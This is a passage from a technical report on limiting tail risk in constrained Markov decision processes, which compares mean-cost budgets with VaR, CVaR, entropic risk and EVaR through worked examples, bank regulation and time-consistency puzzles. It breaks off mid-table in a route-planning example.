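# Limiting the tail of total cost in sequential decisions: quantiles, conditional value-at-risk and entropic risk

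## Why is a limit on average cost not enough?

In a sequential decision problem, a system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. An operator may open and close the valves of a stormwater network through a month of rain, a doctor may adjust a drug dose between treatment cycles, or a robot may drive across a cluttered floor. An unwanted quantity, such as overflow, toxicity or collisions, adds up to a total cost, which varies by chance from run to run even when the rule for choosing actions stays the same. Engineers and researchers in operations research, control and reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error) usually limit the average of this total. The average can be low even if a few runs are disastrous, so a second family of limits applies to the bad runs directly.

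### A robot and its budget

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost and usually a reward for each step, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

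One example is a simulated robot from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test problems that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later rebuilt and extended in *Safety-Gymnasium*. The robot drives about a flat floor towards a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The state consists of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the goal and the hazards. The actions are turning and driving. The layout is random and changes at the start of each run.

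A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. A trajectory is one complete run, and an episode is a trajectory with a fixed end, here after 1,000 steps. The total cost C is the sum of the step costs along one trajectory, so for this robot it is the number of steps spent in hazards. C is random because the same policy has a different total on an easy floor than on a crowded one.

The constrained MDP adds a budget d to this model. Writing R for the total reward and E for the average over all trajectories that a policy can produce, the problem is to

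maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this framework the "de-facto standard". They prefer a constraint because it states the safety requirement directly, as a budget. The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but nobody can work out the right penalty from the requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cut through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

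A limit on expected cost still allows some episodes to cost far more than the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example for this kind of robot with d = 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 cost 0 and 10 cost 100. The mean is 10, within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averages 100, four times the budget. A robot that spends exactly 10 steps in hazards in every episode has the same mean, so the constraint does not distinguish between the two. Tetteh and Fleming also measured such a case in real training, with a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204 on one task in the benchmark.

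The limit on the mean restricts the tail somewhat. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability of C reaching a level x is at most E[C]/x. With E[C] ≤ 25, at most one episode in ten can reach 250, and at most one in forty can reach 1,000, the cost when this robot spends every step in a hazard. Few designers would accept one such episode in forty as safe.

### Why the average became the standard

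A limit on the mean can be reasonable when a system runs thousands of times and its costs add up, like a fuel bill, because the total is then very nearly the mean times the number of runs. Ray and colleagues use roughly this argument for their measure of safety over the whole of training, saying that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. They concede that a training run with wild swings in cost can have the same average as a steady one and is clearly worse. The argument therefore depends on harm being proportional to cost, which is plausible for seconds spent near a fragile object but much less so for the depth of a flood.

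The larger reason is computational. Averages add up over steps, and that makes dynamic programming work.

Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem backwards, from the last step to the first. Let V_t(s) be the smallest expected cost from step t to the end, for a system in state s. After the final step T nothing remains to pay, so V_T(s) = 0 everywhere. For every earlier step,

V_t(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ],

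where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. In words, the cost of an action is what it costs now plus the average of what remains from wherever it leads; *Assured RL* (2020) contains the same recursion for the probability of damage. Suppose the robot can cut a corner through a hazard at a cost of 1. With probability 0.75 it then reaches a spot from which the expected remaining cost is 3, and with probability 0.25 a spot from which it is 7. The action's expected total is 1 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 5. The planner compares that 5 with the figures for the other actions, keeps the smallest, and moves one step further back. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

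That calculation gives 5 whether the 7 is a steady cost or the average of a total of 70 that occurs one time in ten and is otherwise zero. The method takes little computation because it summarises the future with one number per state and step, but that number leaves out the tail of the distribution. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe this as the key limitation of what they call the risk-neutral approach, which ignores every feature of the cost distribution other than the mean, including its spread and the average in its upper tail.

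A budget complicates the recursion only a little. The usual device is a multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price on cost that turns the constrained problem into the maximisation of

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

Reward and cost are both sums over steps, so the planner can combine them into a single step reward r − λc and solve an ordinary MDP, then raise λ if the average cost is above d and lower it if the average cost is below d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this shared structure as a reason the expected-cost limit is popular. For a known model there is also an exact method, which *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) traces to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs. The method's unknowns are the expected number of times the system uses each action in each state.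 Expected reward and expected cost are linear in those numbers, so a standard linear program finds the best policy.

Both methods adjust λ based only on E[C] − d, so, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, two policies with the same mean cost lead to the same adjustment, however differently their costs are distributed across episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) has a small example in which the effect of limiting only average damage can be computed. There are two actions. "Left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage and leaves the system where it was, while "right" ends the run. Under a limit c on expected damage, the best memoryless policy (one that looks only at the current state) goes left each time with probability c/(1 + c), which makes the expected damage exactly c. If c = 5, that probability is 5/6, so one run in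 six ends immediately with no damage and no reward, while about 13 runs in 100 do more than twice the permitted average damage. A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and does exactly 5 units of damage every time. According to Altman's theory, which Castellano and colleagues cite, memoryless policies are always good enough under a limit of this kind, but only as far as averages are concerned.

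### Three other things to limit

Instead of limiting the mean cost, one can limit the cost of every trajectory, the probability of exceeding the budget, or the size of the worst outcomes. People often use "safe" for all of these without saying which they mean, but a policy can easily meet one limit and fail another. The comparison below places the policy from Tetteh and Fleming's example between two invented ones, each with a mean cost of 10.

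| Policy, over 100 episodes | Mean cost | Share of episodes above 25 | Average of the worst tenth | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode costs 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 99 cost 0, 1 costs 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

An almost-sure constraint, P(C ≤ d) = 1, limits the total cost of every trajectory. With d = 25, only the steady policy meets it.

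A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, or chance constraint, has the form P(C > d) ≤ α. This amounts to a limit on a quantile of C, which finance calls the value-at-risk. With α = 0.05 the steady policy passes and the 90/10 policy fails. The policy with one episode of 1,000 passes as well, because exceeding the budget by 975 counts the same as exceeding it by 1. (The phrase "chance-constrained MDP" also has another use, as *Chance-constrained selection* warns, for problems in which the costs or rewards themselves are uncertain numbers.)

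Limiting the size of the worst outcomes requires a measure of how bad they are. The most common is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of C over the worst fraction α of trajectories. Another is entropic risk, which weights large costs exponentially. A CVaR limit of 25 with α = 0.1 rules out both risky policies. However, the two policies have the same CVaR, because ten episodes that cost 100 and one that costs 1,000 give the same average over the worst tenth.

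Some of these limits imply others. If every trajectory's cost stays within d, so does the average cost of the worst tenth. If that average stays within d, so does the overall mean, and at most a tenth of trajectories exceed d. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this last implication to treat a CVaR limit as a safe substitute for a probability limit. A probability limit does not imply a CVaR limit, however. Under the 90/10 policy, exactly a tenth of episodes exceed 25, but those episodes average 100.

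Whether to limit the probability of a large cost or the average of the worst costs depends on the harm. Wang and Chapman illustrate the difference with a city's stormwater network that can spill into a combined sewer. An operator might set the valves to minimise the probability that the monthly spill exceeds some volume. An engineer deciding how large to build the system might look for a capacity that keeps the average spill in the worst 1% of cases below that volume, because how far a bad month exceeds it matters a great deal for that decision.

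The probability limit can be written as a limit on an average. Define a new cost that is 1 if the whole trajectory exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is P(C > d), so, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes, the problem has the form of a constrained MDP. But this new cost is not a sum of step costs that depend only on the current state. Whether a step into a hazard takes the robot's total cost over 25 depends on how many such steps it has already taken, and the Bellman equation above does not track that count.

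One can instead choose an ordinary step cost whose average bounds the probability. Wachi and colleagues describe the usual method for a robot that must avoid unsafe states, which is to limit the expected number of steps spent in them. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most that expected number, so a limit of 0.1 guarantees a probability of at most 10%. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. In the 90/10 example, the robot enters a hazard in exactly 10% of episodes, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 10, a hundred times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitable step cost can imply a probability limit, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

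### Why not forbid every bad run?

The simplest requirement would be that no trajectory exceeds the budget. In a stochastic system, this is often impossible, or possible only for a policy that does nothing useful.

Castellano and colleagues show why with an equation that looks much like Bellman's. Let k(s, a) be the smallest damage budget that some policy can be certain to respect after taking action a in state s. Then

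k(s, a) = max over s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where D is 1 if damage is possible on the way from s to s′ and 0 if it is not. The average over next states has become a maximum, and the probabilities have dropped out altogether, apart from the question whether each one is zero. A next state with a probability of one in a million counts as fully as a next state with a probability of a half.

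Suppose the robot has to work in a narrow passage between hazards, and at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that its wheels slip and put it inside a hazard for that step. Over 1,000 steps the expected cost is 0.001, and if the slips are independent, the probability of more than 25 is below one in 10^100. But the robot could slip at every step, so the smallest budget it can be certain to respect is 1,000. To guarantee a budget of 25, it would have to stay out of the passage for nearly the whole episode and perhaps give up the goal. If the disturbance has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, there may be nowhere on the floor far enough from a hazard to guarantee that budget.

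Almost-sure limits reduce performance even where they can be guaranteed; Wachi and colleagues observe that they usually bring higher safety and lower reward. Wang and Chapman consider worst-case design appropriate when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Aerospace engineers have met those conditions and used worst-case design with great success. Elsewhere the bounds are often a guess. Even the equation for k requires knowing which transitions are possible, and Castellano and colleagues calculate that detecting all of them from samples takes a number of trials per state and action that grows as 1/μ, where μ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For the slipping wheel, that means millions of trials per state and action.

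A limit on the tail falls between a limit on the mean and a limit on the worst case. It permits bad runs but restricts how often they happen or how bad they are. This report covers how to measure the tail, why the plan that is best for it at the start can look wrong halfway through, and what a policy must remember to keep within such a limit. It also covers when one can prove that such a limit holds, train a system to meet it or certify it from data, and how much protection it provides against a catastrophe.

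## What do quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk each measure?

Quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk each reduce the distribution of the total cost C to one number, and for the same policy those numbers can differ by a factor of fifty. Take a policy whose total cost is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.09 and 1,000 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the outcome with cost 1,000.

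### The quantile

The value-at-risk at tail mass α is the smallest number that C exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(C) = min { x : P(C > x) ≤ α }.

Let α = 0.05. The example cost exceeds 0 with probability 0.10, which is more than α, and exceeds 10 with probability 0.01, so its VaR is 10. Limiting the VaR to d is equivalent to the chance constraint of the previous section. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two forms with a farmer who fears a bad harvest and can ask either how likely a yield below 2 tons is or what yield to count on with 90% confidence.

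If the worst outcome costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the VaR is still 10.

The VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. At α = 0.01 the example's VaR is 10, but at any smaller α it is 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this instability "distressing" in a measure on which enormous sums of money may depend. More data does not always fix this, as shown by a theorem that Acerbi and Tasche (2001) cite in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, which covers samples from distributions with such a gap at the quantile. The usual estimate for α = 0.01 is the cost ranked at the edge of the worst 1% of the sample. In the example, it keeps switching between 10 and 1,000 however large the sample grows.

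### The average of the worst runs

CVaR is the average of the VaR over all tail masses from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

In the example, VaR_u is 1,000 for u below 0.01 and 10 for u from 0.01 to 0.05, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 208. Of the 100 typical trajectories, the worst five are the one that costs 1,000 and four of the nine that cost 10, and their average cost is 208. If the worst cost rises to 10,000, the CVaR rises to 2,008.

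The other five trajectories that cost 10 do not count, and it does not matter which four of the nine do, since they all cost the same. Many texts describe CVaR as the average cost given that the cost reaches the VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution. In the example, however, a cost of at least 10 has probability 0.10, twice the intended 0.05, and the average over that event is 109. The average given that the cost exceeds the VaR is also wrong, because only the worst 1% of trajectories cost more than 10, and their average is 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the correct value always lies between these two averages or equals one of them. They describe the correct definition as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile. The split gives a weight of 0.8 to the VaR of 10 and 0.2 to the average of 1,000 beyond it, which again makes 208.

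Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show another case where the shortcut fails. They use payoffs, so the worst runs are those with the lowest values. In their example, half of the runs pay exactly 2, and the payoffs of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The shortcut adds up the payoffs of all runs at or below the quantile, each weighted by its probability, and divides by p, the fraction of worst runs being averaged. For any p above one half, the quantile is 2, so the sum includes every run and stays at 1.25. The result therefore falls as p grows, when it should rise, because a larger p only adds runs with the best payoff. At p = 0.75, the shortcut gives 1.67, but the correct average is 1.

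Lumps of this kind are normal in sequential problems with countable costs. For example, the robot's total cost is a number of steps, so many episodes have the same total.

CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile, among other names. Some authors have also used "tail VaR" and "mean shortfall" for averages that do not split the lump of probability at the quantile, so a reader has to check the formula. Acerbi and Tasche consider even the word "conditional" misleading, because when the distribution has lumps, no event that depends only on the cost has the right probability to condition on.

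### A formula that finds the tail by itself

The definition requires finding the quantile first. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula finds the quantile and the average together. For any threshold η, let

F(η) = η + E[(C − η)₊]/α,

where (C − η)₊ is the amount by which C exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Then

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of F(η),

and the VaR is a value of η that reaches the minimum.

Raising η by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε. It also reduces the excess by ε on every trajectory that costs more than η, so the second term falls by about ε·P(C > η)/α. As η rises, F therefore decreases while P(C > η) is larger than α and increases once it is smaller, so F reaches its minimum at the VaR.

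It remains to check the value of F there. Write v for the VaR and p for P(C > v), which is at most α. The worst fraction α of trajectories consists of all those that cost more than v, which have probability p, and enough of those that cost exactly v to make up the remaining α − p. Their costs, weighted by probability, add up to

(p·v + E[(C − v)₊]) + (α − p)·v = α·v + E[(C − v)₊].

Dividing by α gives F(v), so the minimum is the average cost of the worst fraction α, with the lump split correctly.

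In the example with α = 0.05, F(0) = 0 + 10.9/0.05 = 218, F(10) = 10 + (0.01 × 990)/0.05 = 208, and F(100) = 100 + (0.01 × 900)/0.05 = 280. The CVaR is 208, and every η other than 10 overstates it. A designer can therefore prove CVaR_α(C) ≤ d by finding a single η with F(η) ≤ d, and such an η exists whenever the limit holds. Planning methods for CVaR rely on this formula because, for a fixed η, it is the expectation of a function of the total cost.

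The formula also works with N sampled costs. The expectation becomes an average, and one extra variable and two linear inequalities represent each excess. Rockafellar and Uryasev use this to put CVaR limits into linear programs for investment portfolios, even at several values of α at once. No similar method works for VaR, because VaR is the location of the minimum, while CVaR is its value. They explain that the location of a minimum typically changes much more erratically than its value when the problem changes, and they prove that CVaR, unlike VaR, always changes continuously with α.

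### CVaR as a mean under a worse model

CVaR can also be written as the answer to a question about errors in the model. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of trajectories, subject to the rule that no trajectory's probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α. The highest mean cost that the adversary can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR_α(C) = max { E[wC] : 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α, E[w] = 1 }.

Here w is the factor that multiplies each trajectory's probability, and the condition E[w] = 1 keeps the new probabilities summing to 1. With α = 0.05 the largest factor is 20, so the adversary raises the probability of the outcome that costs 1,000 from 0.01 to 0.20 and assigns the remaining 0.80 to the outcome that costs 10. The new mean is 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.80 × 10 = 208.

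The minimum formula shows why the adversary can do no better. For any permitted w and any η,

E[wC] ≤ η + E[w(C − η)₊] ≤ η + E[(C − η)₊]/α = F(η),

because C is at most η + (C − η)₊ and w is at most 1/α. No reweighting gives a mean above the smallest F(η), which is the CVaR. The weights that Acerbi and Tasche use to represent the tail average reach that value: they are 1/α beyond the quantile, zero below it, and something in between on the lump.

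Requiring CVaR_0.05(C) ≤ d is therefore equivalent to requiring that the mean cost stay at or below d even if the model understates the probability of some trajectories by a factor of up to 20. This doesn't protect against a disaster to which the model gives probability zero, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero.

### Exponential weighting

Entropic risk has no cut-off at a quantile:

Ent_β(C) = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)], with β > 0.

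One computes entropic risk by taking the exponential of each trajectory's cost, averaging, and converting the average back into units of cost with the logarithm. Because the exponential grows increasingly fast, large costs get more weight than their probability alone would give them. Marthe and colleagues trace the use of entropic risk in MDPs to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

The parameter β determines how strong the pull is. At β = 0.001 the entropic risk of the example is about 18, not far above the mean of 10.9. At β = 0.01 it is about 540. Entropic risk approaches the mean as β approaches zero, and the largest possible cost, here 1,000, as β grows. The exponential starts to matter at a cost of roughly 1/β. At β = 0.001 that is 1,000, which the worst trajectory only just reaches. At β = 0.01 it is 100, a tenth of the worst trajectory's cost.

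Entropic risk has an adversary of its own, who may change probabilities by any factor but pays for doing so. Writing P for the model's probabilities and Q for the changed ones, the entropic risk is the largest value of

E_Q[C] − (1/β)·KL(Q‖P),

where KL, the relative entropy, is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q/P. A large β makes changes cheap. At β = 0.001 the best response raises the probability of the 1,000 outcome from 1% to about 2.7%. At β = 0.01 it raises it to more than 99%.

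In practice, β is harder to choose than α. A regulator can explain the worst 5% of trajectories, but few people could say whether β = 0.003 is prudent for a stormwater system, and Marthe and colleagues describe β as hard to interpret. Entropic risk can also be infinite when the cost has a heavy upper tail, even if the CVaR is finite. This cannot happen with finitely many steps and bounded step costs.

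### From entropic risk back to the quantile

One can replace β by a tail mass, using an inequality that bounds a probability by an exponential average. For any β > 0, Markov's inequality, applied to exp(βC), gives

P(C ≥ x) ≤ exp(−βx)·E[exp(βC)].

This is Chernoff's bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for x gives

x = Ent_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α).

C exceeds this x with probability at most α, so x is an upper bound on the VaR. In the example with α = 0.05, the bound is about 3,014 at β = 0.001 and about 840 at β = 0.01. The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Marthe and colleagues credit to Ahmadi-Javid (2012), is the smallest bound that any β gives:

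EVaR_α(C) = inf over β > 0 of { Ent_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α) }.

For the example the best β is about 0.0058, and the EVaR is about 768.

At the same tail mass α, VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. The first inequality holds because CVaR averages costs that are at least the VaR. The second holds because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so for every β > 0, exp(β·CVaR) is at most the average of exp(βC) over the worst fraction α. That average is at most E[exp(βC)]/α, since the tail weights never exceed 1/α. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives CVaR_α(C) ≤ Ent_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α) for every β > 0, and so CVaR_α(C) ≤ EVaR_α(C).

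The following values are for the example as it stands and for the same distribution with a worst cost of 10,000.

| Measure | Worst cost 1,000 | Worst cost 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.9 | 100.9 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 208 | 2,008 |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | 768 | 7,677 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 18 | 5,399 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 540 | 9,539 |

EVaR is a safe substitute for CVaR, because a policy that keeps the EVaR within the budget also keeps the CVaR and the VaR within it. But an EVaR limit can rule out policies that a CVaR limit would allow. With a budget of 300, the original example's CVaR is well below the budget, but its EVaR is far above it.

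The exponential also separates policies with the same CVaR. The previous section's two risky policies, one with ten episodes that cost 100 each and the other with one that costs 1,000, have the same CVaR at α = 0.1, but their EVaRs at that tail mass are 100 and about 641. A designer who prefers CVaR can add a second limit at α = 0.01, where the two CVaRs are 100 and 1,000.

### Which properties should a measure of risk have?

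Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called measures that satisfy all of them "coherent". For costs C and C′, a constant k and a measure ρ, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ C′ in every case, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′).
- Translation invariance: ρ(C + k) = ρ(C) + k, so a certain extra cost adds exactly its own amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kC) = k·ρ(C) for k ≥ 0, so measuring the cost in other units only converts the risk.
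- Subadditivity: ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′), so combining two costs never creates risk that the separate figures leave out.

All the measures above satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, 2026), but they differ on the other two properties.

VaR is not subadditive, so the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each independently causes a cost of 100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05 each pump has a VaR of 0, since 0.04 is less than 0.05. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than 0.05, so the VaR of the total is 100. A shortcut for CVaR is to take the average cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. Acerbi and Tasche use a similar example, with two bonds that never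 default together, to show that this shortcut also breaks subadditivity. For the two pumps, it gives 4 each and about 102 for the total.

The correct CVaR is 80 for each pump and about 103 for the total, well below the sum of 160. CVaR is subadditive because any reweighting the adversary can apply to C + C′ is also allowed for C and C′ separately, so the mean of each cost under that reweighting is at most its own CVaR. A designer can therefore divide a CVaR budget among subsystems, and if each stays within its share, the CVaR of the total stays within the budget, whatever the dependence between them.

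Entropic risk satisfies neither property in general. If every cost in the example is ten times as large, the entropic risk at β = 0.001 rises from about 18 to about 5,399, a factor of 300. Changing the unit from litres to decilitres has the same effect unless one also divides β by ten. Marthe and colleagues note this problem for financial outcomes in different currencies but consider it milder in MDPs, where researchers typically normalise rewards. Subadditivity fails when costs coincide. If two sewers overflow in the same storms and each has the example's distribution, the entropic risk of their total cost at β = 0.001 is about 64, while their separate entropic risks sum to about 36. If the two costs are independent, their entropic risks add up exactly.

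EVaR is coherent, although the entropic risks it is derived from are not. When the costs grow tenfold, the best β shrinks to a tenth and the EVaR grows exactly tenfold.

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, find positive homogeneity questionable from a financial point of view, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much an investor scales it up. The same doubt applies to physical harm, since a drain that copes with one unit of excess water may collapse under ten. Föllmer and Weber prefer to require convexity, ρ(λC + (1 − λ)C′) ≤ λρ(C) + (1 − λ)ρ(C′) for λ between 0 and 1, which still means that diversification does not increase risk. Entropic risk is convex. VaR is not convex in general, although it is for jointly normal outcomes when α is at most one half.

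### From VaR to expected shortfall in bank regulation

Banks have long had to hold capital in proportion to such measures, and for years the standard measure for trading losses was VaR at α = 0.01. After the financial crisis, regulators found that it had relied too much on a single model of the recent past. In 2009, as Föllmer and Weber recount, the Basel rules added a "stressed" VaR that uses data from periods of market turmoil. In January 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced both with expected shortfall (the banks' name for CVaR) at α = 0.025. The committee said VaR does not adequately capture tail risk.

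Replacing VaR at α = 0.01 with expected shortfall at α = 0.025 makes almost no difference for normally distributed losses, because the two lie 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. A bank must hold more capital under expected shortfall if its rare losses are larger than a normal distribution would predict.

The Basel Committee kept VaR for backtesting, which compares a model's forecasts with the losses that later occur. A VaR forecast is easy to test by counting how often the loss exceeds it. A CVaR forecast is harder to test because it concerns the size of those few losses. Gneiting argued in 2011 that this difficulty is fundamental, since CVaR is not "elicitable". A quantity is elicitable if there is a score, a function of the forecast and the outcome, whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and VaR has one too.

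No such score exists for CVaR, as a small calculation shows. At α = 0.05, a cost that is always 208 has the same CVaR as the three-outcome example. If a score worked for CVaR, a forecast of 208 would have the lowest expected score for both costs. It would then also have the lowest expected score when a coin toss decides which of the two costs occurs, because that expected score is the average of the other two. But the CVaR of the resulting cost is (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.045 × 208)/0.05, or about 287. By the same calculation, a policy that picks at random between two policies, each with a CVaR of 208, can have a much higher CVaR than either.

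Föllmer and Weber cite Acerbi and Szekely (2014) and Davis (2013) for other views on whether backtesting needs elicitability. Acerbi and Szekely argue that ranking competing models requires a score, whereas a backtest checks whether one model's forecasts fit the record, and they propose tests of expected shortfall that do this. Another partial remedy is to judge forecasts of VaR and CVaR together, since scores exist for the pair.

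Despite these replies, CVaR's dependence on rare events remains a practical difficulty. If the probability of the 1,000 outcome were 0.005 instead of 0.01, and the outcome that costs 10 were more likely by the same amount, the CVaR at α = 0.05 would fall from 208 to 109, while the VaR would still be 10. Föllmer and Weber describe a trade-off between sensitivity to the tail, which measures like CVaR have by design, and robustness, which quantiles have because they lack that sensitivity. They report that Kou and Peng (2014) choose robustness and propose a return to VaR. For a system that might cause a disaster, VaR is a poor basis for a limit, even if it is easier to estimate, because it can stay the same when the disaster becomes ten times worse.

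| Measure | What determines its value | What leaves it unchanged | Parameter to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | The cost at one quantile | Any increase in costs already beyond the quantile | Tail mass α |
| CVaR | The average cost of the worst fraction α | How cost is divided among the trajectories in that fraction | Tail mass α |
| Entropic risk | The whole distribution, with exponential weight on large costs | Only changes that leave the average of exp(βC) the same | β, in units of 1/cost |
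| EVaR | The lowest exponential bound on the quantile | Only changes that leave that lowest bound the same | Tail mass α |

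## Why can the best plan for the tail be overturned halfway through?

A planner who uses the Bellman equation assumes at each step that the agent (the person or machine that acts) will carry out the later steps as planned. The agent never has a reason to deviate if the aim is a low average cost. But when the aim is a low quantile or CVaR, the agent can follow the best plan for a while, solve the same problem again from its current state, and find that a different continuation looks better.

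### When a plan stays best

Let ρ be the measure the agent minimises, such as the mean or the CVaR at a fixed α. At any time the agent can recompute ρ(C), counting the cost so far and using the probabilities from its current state onwards. In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2012) call the resulting series of minimisation problems time-consistent if any policy π that is optimal at time t in state s is also optimal at time t + 1 in every state s′ that it reaches from s with positive probability. In this definition the state includes the whole history.

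The mean passes this test because of the law of iterated expectations,

E[C] = Σ P(s′)·E[C | s′],

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can follow the first step. Suppose that π is optimal at the start, but that in one state, which it reaches with probability p > 0, another continuation costs δ less on average. Replace the continuation in that state and leave the rest of π alone. The overall mean falls by pδ, so π was not optimal after all. The same argument works at every later step.

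This proof relies on the fact that a lower mean in one state, with the other states unchanged, always gives a lower mean overall. CVaR lacks this property.

### A sure cost or a gamble

Each run begins with a fair coin flip. After heads, the run ends at a cost of 0. After tails, the system is in state A, where the agent can either accept a certain cost of 4 or take a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The agent wants the lowest CVaR at α = 0.5.

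| Choice at A | CVaR before the coin toss | CVaR on reaching A |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 3 | 6 |

Before the toss, the gamble has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 probability of costing 10, so its CVaR is 0.15 × 10/0.5 = 3. At A, that probability is 0.3, so the CVaR is 0.3 × 10/0.5 = 6. The best plan at the start is therefore to gamble, but an agent that reaches A and applies the same measure will pay.

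The two calculations average over different trajectories. Heads costs nothing, so at the start the worst half of the trajectories are those that pass through A, and CVaR is the mean cost at A, which is 3 for the gamble and 4 for paying. Once the agent is at A, CVaR averages over only the worst half of the trajectories through A, which is the worst quarter of the original ones. An agent that keeps α = 0.5 at A therefore makes the choice it would have made at the start with α = 0.25. To stay with its original aim, it would have to use α = 1 at A, which means minimising the mean.

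With α = 0.5, the adversary from the previous section can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 2. When the agent plans from the start, the adversary uses the whole factor to make tails certain, so it cannot also change the odds of the gamble. If the agent replans at A, the adversary gets a new factor of 2 and raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of tails followed by the bad outcome has then grown by a factor of 4, twice the original limit.

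Quantiles have the same problem. At α = 0.2, the gamble has a VaR of 0 before the toss, because the probability of a cost of 10 is 0.15. At A that probability is 0.3, so the VaR is 10. Paying has a VaR of 4 at both points.

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, states the objection as a principle that the best decision in a state should not depend on scenarios that the agent already knows cannot happen. The coin example violates this principle. Suppose that heads costs 6 instead of 0. Before the toss, paying at A has a CVaR of 6 and gambling there has a CVaR of (0.15 × 10 + 0.35 × 6)/0.5 = 7.2, so the best plan is now to pay. The best action at A therefore depends on what heads would have cost, even though nothing at A has changed. Shapiro traces this dependence to the threshold η in the minimum formula for CVaR, which the planner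 has to choose at the first stage, taking every scenario into account.

### A detour that always takes longer

An agent that keeps switching to the latest optimal policy can do worse than one that settles for a poor compromise. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives an example in which the switching agent is certain to incur a larger total cost than it would have under another policy.

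A traveller drives from A to C through either B or B′, each 10 minutes from A. A 5-minute road leads from B′ to B. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller learns which on reaching B or B′. The drive from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The drive from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic, but in busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2. The traveller minimises the CVaR of the total time at α = 0.2.

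| Policy | Minutes, normal traffic | Minutes, busy traffic | CVaR from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 120 |
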